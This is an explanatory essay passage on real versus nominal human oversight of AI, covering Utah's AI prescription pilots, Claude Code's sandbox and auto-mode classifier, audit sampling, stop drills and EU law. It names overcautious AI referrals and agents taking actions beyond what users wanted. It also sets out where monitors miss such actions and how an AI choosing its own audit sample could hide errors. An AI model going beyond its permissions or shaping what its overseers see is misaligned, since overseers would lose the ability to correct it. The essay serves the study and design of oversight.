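Utah has put several of these controls into a legal agreement. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2025, the office and the state's professional licensing division signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The state later published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

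The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the original list at 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state has since removed two, butalbital and flecainide, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

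A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It refers the case to a physician if the records conflict, the case falls outside the guidelines or the answers suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist who receives the renewal.

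#### How physician review shrinks

Doctronic's AI starts under full review and is given more freedom in stages. Utah has approved similar arrangements for Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions, and Nolla Health, whose AI issues new prescriptions for acne.

| Pilot | A physician checks before the prescription goes out | Physicians check every case afterwards | Physicians check only a sample |
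|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample |

Doctronic could originally move to the next phase after physicians had checked 250 prescriptions in total, which is fewer than one and a half per drug on the list. They might have checked dozens of blood pressure renewals and hardly any for blood thinners. An amendment changed the requirement to 250 per group. With nine groups, for example, physicians would check 2,250 before all the groups had advanced. If they found no errors in a group's 250, the rule of three would put that group's error rate below about 1.2%, assuming they never missed one. Moving to the next phase also requires the office's approval.

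Review after the event can catch errors too late or miss them. A patient could take an unsuitable drug for weeks before a monthly check. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 2% wrong, a random 5% sample has a 36% chance of containing no errors.

The standard for advancing matters as much as the number of cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets a threshold for Legion's AI of more than 98% physician agreement in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's original agreement used physician agreement as a benchmark but set no minimum rate.

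A pass mark of this kind tests the physicians as well as the AI. To pass Legion's first phase, the AI can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases. If the physicians, like the insurer's reviewer, wrongly rejected 4% of correct decisions, they would reject about ten of 250 from an AI that never made a mistake. That AI would have only about a 3% chance of passing. An AI that made many mistakes would pass if the physicians approved everything. Sentinel cases would show whether a high agreement rate came from a good AI or from inattentive physicians.

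#### Early results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results, published in May 2026. At that stage, every renewal still needed a physician's approval. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the first physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

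The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Nobody rechecked the other 91% for renewals that the first physician had wrongly approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the published sample was small.

The figures do suggest that physician review caused some unnecessary delay. Of every 90 recommendations the first physician questioned, the second considered about 60 appropriate. If the second was right, about two-thirds of the objections were mistaken. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a reason to doubt that the AI is usually the one at fault when they disagree.

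The AI was also cautious. Physicians thought 31% of the cases it had referred on clinical grounds did not need referral. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more cases. The existing results would not cover the retuned version, so it should have to qualify for lighter review again.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

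#### Who controls the pilot

Utah's formal authority to stop the pilot is about as strong as it could be. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason. The agreement lasts 12 months and does not renew automatically, although the office may grant up to two one-year extensions. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the office records no extension in its published answers. When a pilot ends, the old rule applies again and its patients get renewals from a clinician, as other patients do. This makes the system much easier to stop than one that has replaced its human staff.

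The state already had the right to terminate the pilot, but its real authority is weaker because the early figures came from the company's own physicians. The state has started an independent review, and the law requires the office to audit companies while their agreements are in force. The review and audits matter more for the state's control of the pilot than the right to terminate it.

The state's Medical Licensing Board had relevant expertise but no part in the original decision, and it learned of the pilot only after the launch. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and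 KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the department declined to end the pilot. The state's reply was reasonable for the first phase but did not address what would happen once the review became lighter. The office has since set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah therefore also depends on the agency not changing its position.

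#### Who is liable

A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, including those no physician has individually examined. The company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure, and patients keep their right to sue.

The physician's position is less clear. In its published answers, the office describes the named physician as responsible and says that licensing standards for physicians are unchanged. But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient. This makes the physician less likely to become a liability sponge, at least where their licence is concerned. But the named physician may not have examined the case and may not face professional discipline for it, so accountability rests mainly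 on the company, its insurance and the courts.

#### New prescriptions for acne

Starting a treatment is riskier than continuing one, so Nolla's limits are tighter. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Software blocks or refers anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

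Under the state's general terms for pilots like this one, the company must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which immediately suspends autonomous prescribing and returns every case to physician review. This works only if enough physicians are available to take over at short notice. Nolla would have little trouble finding them for a few hundred patients, but a service with a million patients would need to plan in advance for how to find them.

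### Keeping people from acting at the wrong moment

Returning control to people can be dangerous if they have to act before they understand the problem. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a misleading instrument reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they reduced the flow, and about half the core melted.

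Engineers responded by giving people more time. German safety standards required nuclear plants to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without relying on the operators. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor extends this to 72 hours for the accidents it was designed to withstand. Gravity, evaporation and natural circulation remove the heat, so the safety systems need no pumps or outside power. After three days, people have to replenish the cooling water.

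The operators can use that time to work out what has happened and call in specialists. They usually still have controls and could make a mistake with them, but the design removes the pressure to act immediately. Its main weakness is that engineers can only plan for accidents they have thought of. An unexpected one may require people to act quickly after years of not having to.

An insurer could use the same principle on a small scale. If an alarm goes off at three in the morning, software could hold every payment above £5,000 and let smaller ones continue. A manager would then decide at nine, with the figures available, instead of choosing between two bad options while half asleep.

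Driverless taxis face the opposite constraint, because a car in traffic can't wait three days. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, has remote staff who advise the cars but ordinarily don't drive them. If roadworks block a street, the car can send a question and its camera images to a remote worker, who can answer or suggest a path. The car's software still controls the steering and brakes, and it can reject a suggestion that appears unsafe. Remote workers see the road through cameras, after a short delay, so they would struggle to brake in time for a child.

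A remote worker's advice can still make the result worse. The US National Transportation Safety Board described an incident in Austin in January 2026 in which a Waymo car sent a remote worker a question about whether a school bus had its warning signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the stopped bus. Preventing the worker from steering the car had removed one way for a person to cause an accident, but the worker's answer still contributed to the car's decision.

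Remote staff can also become a bottleneck. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but some of them first requested confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked streets. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. A system that waits for people needs a safe way to continue when nobody answers, particularly if one event can produce thousands of requests.

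### Permissions for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, originally relied heavily on case-by-case approval. A coding agent would wait for the user to click "yes" before it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since a careful user would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. But Anthropic described users as paying less attention over time, and someone who clicks "yes" dozens of times an hour may have real authority over very few of the commands they formally control.

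Many users have given up approving each step. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

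Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for signs of trouble. That is plausible, but the data did not come from an experiment. People who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may differ from those who quit, and they may assign it longer tasks with more chances to interrupt. An interruption also does not show that the agent was doing something wrong.

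Developers have replaced much of the case-by-case approval with limits on what the agent can reach. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts the agent to certain files and internet addresses. The agent can act freely inside these limits and needs permission only to go outside them. In Anthropic's own use, this cut permission requests by 84%, perhaps leaving few enough that people might actually read them. The sandbox doesn't assess whether actions inside the limits are sensible, so an agent with access to a folder can still delete the wrong file in it.

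Anthropic's "auto mode", introduced in March 2026, uses a second AI model to decide whether to block an action. This model receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. In Anthropic's tests, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

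Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 go too far. At these rates, the second model would block about 17 of the 20, along with 40 harmless actions. Most of its blocks would be mistaken, but each mistaken block would do little damage because the agent can look for a safer way to do the same thing. The system stops and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This is a clear improvement for a user who would otherwise have approved everything, but it could be worse for one who reads every request before a change to a company's live database.

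Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the permission can last indefinitely for that project. A user who allows a test script in March may have forgotten the permission by December, when the script does something different. If permissions expired after a month, or whenever the script changed, the user would have to decide again when there was something new to consider.

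## When control without case work is real

The insurer's head of claims could decide no claims herself but still set the AI's aims, cap its payments and have the right to switch it off. She might still have very little control, for example if changing a setting doesn't have the effect she expects, or if she sees only the figures the vendor sends her. A reviewer who approves every claim without reading it also has little control.

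### Tracking and tracing

One influential definition of real control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions that a system must meet:

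- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Both conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. Somebody with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so their behaviour doesn't respond to their reasons. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

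Tracking concerns what a system would do if the facts were different, so a good record doesn't prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most wolf photographs. The insurer's AI could similarly be right on 98% of claims but refuse every claim with a handwritten invoice, including those from honest plumbers' customers, because fraudsters had often used handwritten invoices in the past.

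Tracing allows for a gap in time between a person's decision and its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Tracing can fail even when everyone involved acts in good faith. The programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one then both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use.

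A system can meet both conditions and still do harm. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon, and an insurer could fully control an AI that cheats its customers.

### An overseer who decides no cases

Suppose the head of claims audits 500 random decisions a month and changes none. The AI can still meet the tracking condition, because the relevant reasons may include those of a lawmaker or designer, not just those of the person closest to the case.

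If the directors relax the filing deadline for bereaved customers, the AI should start accepting late claims from them and keep refusing other late claims. The insurer could test this on copies of 100 old late claims, each in two versions that differ only in whether the customer's husband or wife had just died. If the AI gets both versions right in all 100 pairs, its failure rate on such pairs is probably below 3%, by the rule of three. Changing only the customer's postcode should not change the AI's decision. The monthly audit would be a poor substitute, because if ten bereaved customers a month file late, a random 5% sample will include one of them about every two months.

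To satisfy tracing, the head of claims needs to know how often the AI is wrong, which claims it handles badly and what a wrongful refusal does to a customer. She must also understand that she answers for the results. If only the vendor knows about the handwritten invoices, and she assumes the 98% holds for every kind of claim, the insurer has the same gap as the programmers and commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty not to make it unduly hard for users to check a system, so the vendor would share the blame.

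An overseer who decides no cases can therefore have real control under this definition. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist instead that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control doesn't have to be so direct, but they also reject the view that following official procedures is enough, because a commander may follow them without understanding the weapon. A head of claims could likewise sign the audit report every month without understanding the system.

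### Checking whether control works

Tracking and tracing leave out how quickly an overseer can act and at what price. An organisation can test these practical matters directly.

| Question | Test at the insurer | Sign that control is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the overseer's decision change the AI's behaviour? | Predict which of 200 old claims a new threshold should change, then rerun them | The wrong claims change, or none do |
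| Does it take effect in time? | Add up the time needed to detect a fault, decide and act | Errors become permanent first |
| Does the overseer have information that the AI did not select? | Plant errors in a copy of the records and see whether they reach the report | The report shows nothing unusual |
| Can the overseer afford to use the power? | Compare the daily cost of stopping with that of continuing | Stopping costs more than any likely fault |

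How soon the head of claims can suspend a failing AI depends heavily on the quality of the audit. If the AI's error rate rises to 6%, the alarm described earlier takes about 18 days on average to go off with an auditor who is always right, and about 78 with the insurer's usual one. Suppose it takes another three days to decide and act, and that the insurer can reverse a decision for 30 days. With the better auditor, she can usually still reverse every decision made since the error rate rose. With the usual one, about 1,000 wrong decisions will be too old to reverse by the time she suspends the AI, and a stronger legal right to stop the system would not change that.

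To test the overseer's information, the insurer has to plant enough errors that at least one is likely to appear in the audit results. Each has only a 3% chance of appearing in the usual audit, so the insurer would need about 100 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the AI or its vendor chose the audit sample, it could leave them all out.

The power to switch off an AI can be useless if using it costs too much, even when everything else works. The AI decides 500 claims a day, so at a 6% error rate it makes 30 mistakes, which cost £15,000 at £500 each. If the insurer switches it off, its twenty handlers can decide 200 claims a day. They get 16 wrong, which costs £8,000, and 300 customers have to wait. If each day's wait costs a customer £20, the total is £14,000 on the first day but £20,000 on the second, when 600 customers are waiting, so a sensible manager would switch the faulty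 AI back on after one day.

A partial stop is much cheaper. Suppose the fault affects only one category of 50 claims a day, and the AI now gets 21 of them wrong. If handlers took over that category, they would get four wrong. The AI would get nine of the other 450 claims wrong, so the insurer would have 13 errors a day, costing £6,500, and no backlog. The ability to suspend one category may therefore give the head of claims more practical control than the power to shut down the whole system.

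These tests need repeating, because an overseer who passes when the system is new might fail a year later. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that AI systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, which made people less able to spot even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and making sure they can use their override rights in practice.

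### Drills of the stop power

Nobody knows whether a stop power works until someone has used it. US hospitals run their emergency generators under load every month for this reason. Netflix went further and built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, so that its engineers have to design services that keep running when servers fail.

On a quiet morning, the insurer could tell a duty manager to suspend the AI, then time each step. The manager has to find someone with the right access, cut the AI's connection to the payment system, stop payments already in the queue, and send new claims to the handlers. Cutting the connection is safer than telling the AI to stop, because it works even if the AI doesn't follow the instruction.

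A half-day drill would affect about 250 claims. The handlers could decide 100 of them, and the AI could decide the rest that afternoon. Using the handlers' answers would add about six errors. The insurer could avoid these errors by treating the handlers' answers as practice and sending customers the AI's answers once it is running again.

A drill on a quiet day reveals little about the days after a storm, when far more claims arrive. It also leaves out the hardest part, deciding to suspend the AI. To test that, the insurer could show several managers the same invented figures, such as an audited error rate of 5% and a rise in complaints, and ask each separately what they would do. If half would suspend the AI and half wouldn't, customers' protection depends on which manager is on duty.

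### Which human roles an overseer can fill

Whether an overseer is enough also depends on why the organisation wants a person involved. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for that person, and someone who only audits samples and controls the system can fill some of them much better than others.

| Role | What the person is for | Can an overseer who decides no cases fill it? |
|---|---|---|
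| Corrective | Improving decisions | By fixing patterns of error, but not most single cases |
| Resilience | Stopping or replacing a failing system | Yes, with a working fallback |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons that make decisions legitimate | For the general policy, but not for one refusal |
| Dignitary | Protecting the dignity of the people affected | Not alone |
| Accountability | Answering for the outcome | Yes, with enough information and power |
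| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about a concern | Yes, even with no real control |
| Friction | Slowing decisions down | Only by limiting the system's pace or expansion |
| Warm body | Preserving a human job | Mostly not |
| Interface | Helping people deal with the system | No, somebody must be available to them |

The stand-in role is the worrying one because a person can fill it without doing anything useful. If a law or company policy requires only "a human in the loop", an organisation can comply by appointing a stand-in while the public assumes that somebody is correcting errors. Specifying the person's role makes it possible to check whether they can fill it.

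### Objections

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that these policies do damage beyond failing to correct errors. Wilson and colleagues quote its claim that they create a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. An agency can defend a bad system by pointing to the official who had the final say.

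Sampled oversight could serve the same purpose. The insurer could advertise its 500 audits a month and never act on them. But audits, unlike a reviewer's signature, at least produce an error rate that can count against the system. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they get public approval to adopt it. An insurer could do something similar by publishing its suspension threshold in advance and its results every month. That would answer much of the objection, but only if someone outside the company could verify the figures.

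Elish objects that oversight can turn the person nearest to a failure into a "liability sponge" or "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault because she had been looking at a phone. But Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off when Uber's software was driving.

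Replacing case review with oversight could just shift the blame from a claims reviewer to the head of claims. To prevent this, the insurer would have to give the head of claims the budget and authority to act on what she finds, and keep a record of what she asked for and who refused it. She also needs to be able to decline responsibility for the system if she doesn't get that budget and authority. If the finance director rejects her request for a better auditor, he should answer for the errors that auditor would have caught in time.

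People who stop deciding cases may also eventually lose the ability to judge the AI's decisions. The Polish colonoscopy study gives this some support, although it couldn't show that AI caused the decline it found. Auditing requires the same ability, because somebody has to establish the right answer to each sampled claim, and an insurer that dismissed all its handlers would soon have nobody to do this. The monthly practice claims described earlier are one way to maintain the skill.

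Even with practice, a director who has never read a refused claim may not realise what a refusal can do to a family, and so may set the wrong trade-off between refusing valid claims and paying invalid ones. Reading a few complete files every month would probably help, even if the director is no better than the AI at deciding them. As AI improves, people may also lose the ability to establish the right answer in the hardest cases. The insurer would then have to rely on later outcomes and on facts that are easier to check than the whole decision.

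Some people will want a human decision however good the AI is. They may feel that a machine can't recognise them as a person, or that someone who takes away their home or liberty should have to face them. Better audits won't address these objections, but an organisation could let people choose who decides their case. If 1,000 of the insurer's customers chose a human handler each month, the handlers would get about 80 of their claims wrong, compared with 20 for the AI. Choosing a handler is still reasonable for a customer who knows this, at least if they bear most of the risk. The choice is harder to defend when a mistake would harm somebody else, as when a court releases a dangerous defendant.

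### What European law requires

The text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
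- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities have to be "appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

None of this is binding yet. Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, was ready, according to the European Parliament's October 2026 briefing *AI Act*. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the insurer in the example, because Annex III includes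 pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not claims for water damage.

For systems that Article 14 does cover, sampled oversight could probably satisfy the article if the overseer can also intervene in cases outside the sample. The article has no general rule that a person must approve every output. It does require case-by-case checks for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This suggests that lawmakers did not intend to require such checks for every system.

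An overseer who can only read last month's audit can't override the system "in any particular situation". They need to be able to intervene in any individual case, for example by holding a payment or reversing a refusal after a complaint. If the output takes effect immediately and can't be undone, a regulator could reasonably expect a check beforehand. No court has yet had to decide when oversight without reviewing each case is enough.

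Appointing a nominal reviewer wouldn't take a system out of these rules. Under the Commission's guidance, human involvement does not by itself remove a system from the high-risk category, though it may matter for an exemption (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026).

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are a contract, legal authority or explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

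The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to claim that a person is involved. As Wilson and colleagues point out, the people affected may then lose the protection without gaining any useful review. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend.

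Article 22 still applies if the insurer reviews only a sample, because nobody looks at the other 9,500 claims. For those, the insurer needs one of the article's exceptions and, in most cases, a person who can hear objections. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article to let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The insurer should check which wording is in force.

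The right to contest a decision can improve accuracy even if handlers are less accurate than the AI overall. Suppose the AI refuses 2,000 claims a month and gets 40 of the refusals wrong. If half of the wrongly refused customers object, and 5% of the others do, handlers will see 118 claims, of which the AI got 20 wrong. With an 8% error rate, the handlers would get about nine wrong. But if 20% of the rightly refused customers object, handlers will see 412 claims and get about 33 wrong, compared with the AI's 20. The insurer could reduce that risk by having handlers first look for something the AI missed, such as a new document, and send doubtful cases to an independent second check.

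### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI much more capable than themselves. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is hard to know how common the view is.

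Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to principles derived from human values. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic responded that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

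Supporters of handing over decisions point to driverless cars. If the evidence shows that these cars are safer than human drivers, they argue, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, if an AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. The JAMA essay makes a similar argument about physicians who correct an AI's diagnoses.

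Other executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing governance to AI but has more mixed views on letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Castro adds that he compared AI government to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says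 he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios, which had published the original report, stood by it.

The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest, since both say that people should govern and both sell systems that do more and more work without human involvement. Amodei's distinction between completing a task and governing is also useful. An AI that decides 10,000 claims under rules the insurer can change is completing a task. It would be governing if it also decided how bad a wrongful refusal is, or whether to renew its own authority. An accuracy record can justify letting an AI complete the task but not letting it govern, because there is no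 agreed right answer about which aims to choose.

The boundary is less clear when many tasks add up. If every insurer used the same AI, the way it decided doubtful cases would in effect become the rule for the whole country, although no legislature had chosen it. Some of Amodei's earlier examples are also hard to classify. Braking a car is a task, but distributing an economy's resources is a large part of governing, even if people set the principles.

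People could also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will displace people as the driving force in society. He thinks people in the industry expect this because they believe it is inevitable, not because they believe it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball considers how people could keep control of their institutions instead. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears a future in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more.

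An organisation can watch for this on a small scale. Each year the insurer could record how long it would take to replace the AI, what a week without it would cost, and how many employees could still decide a claim unaided. If replacing it would take a month now and two years by 2030, the directors will have lost much of their power to refuse renewal, even if they approved every step.
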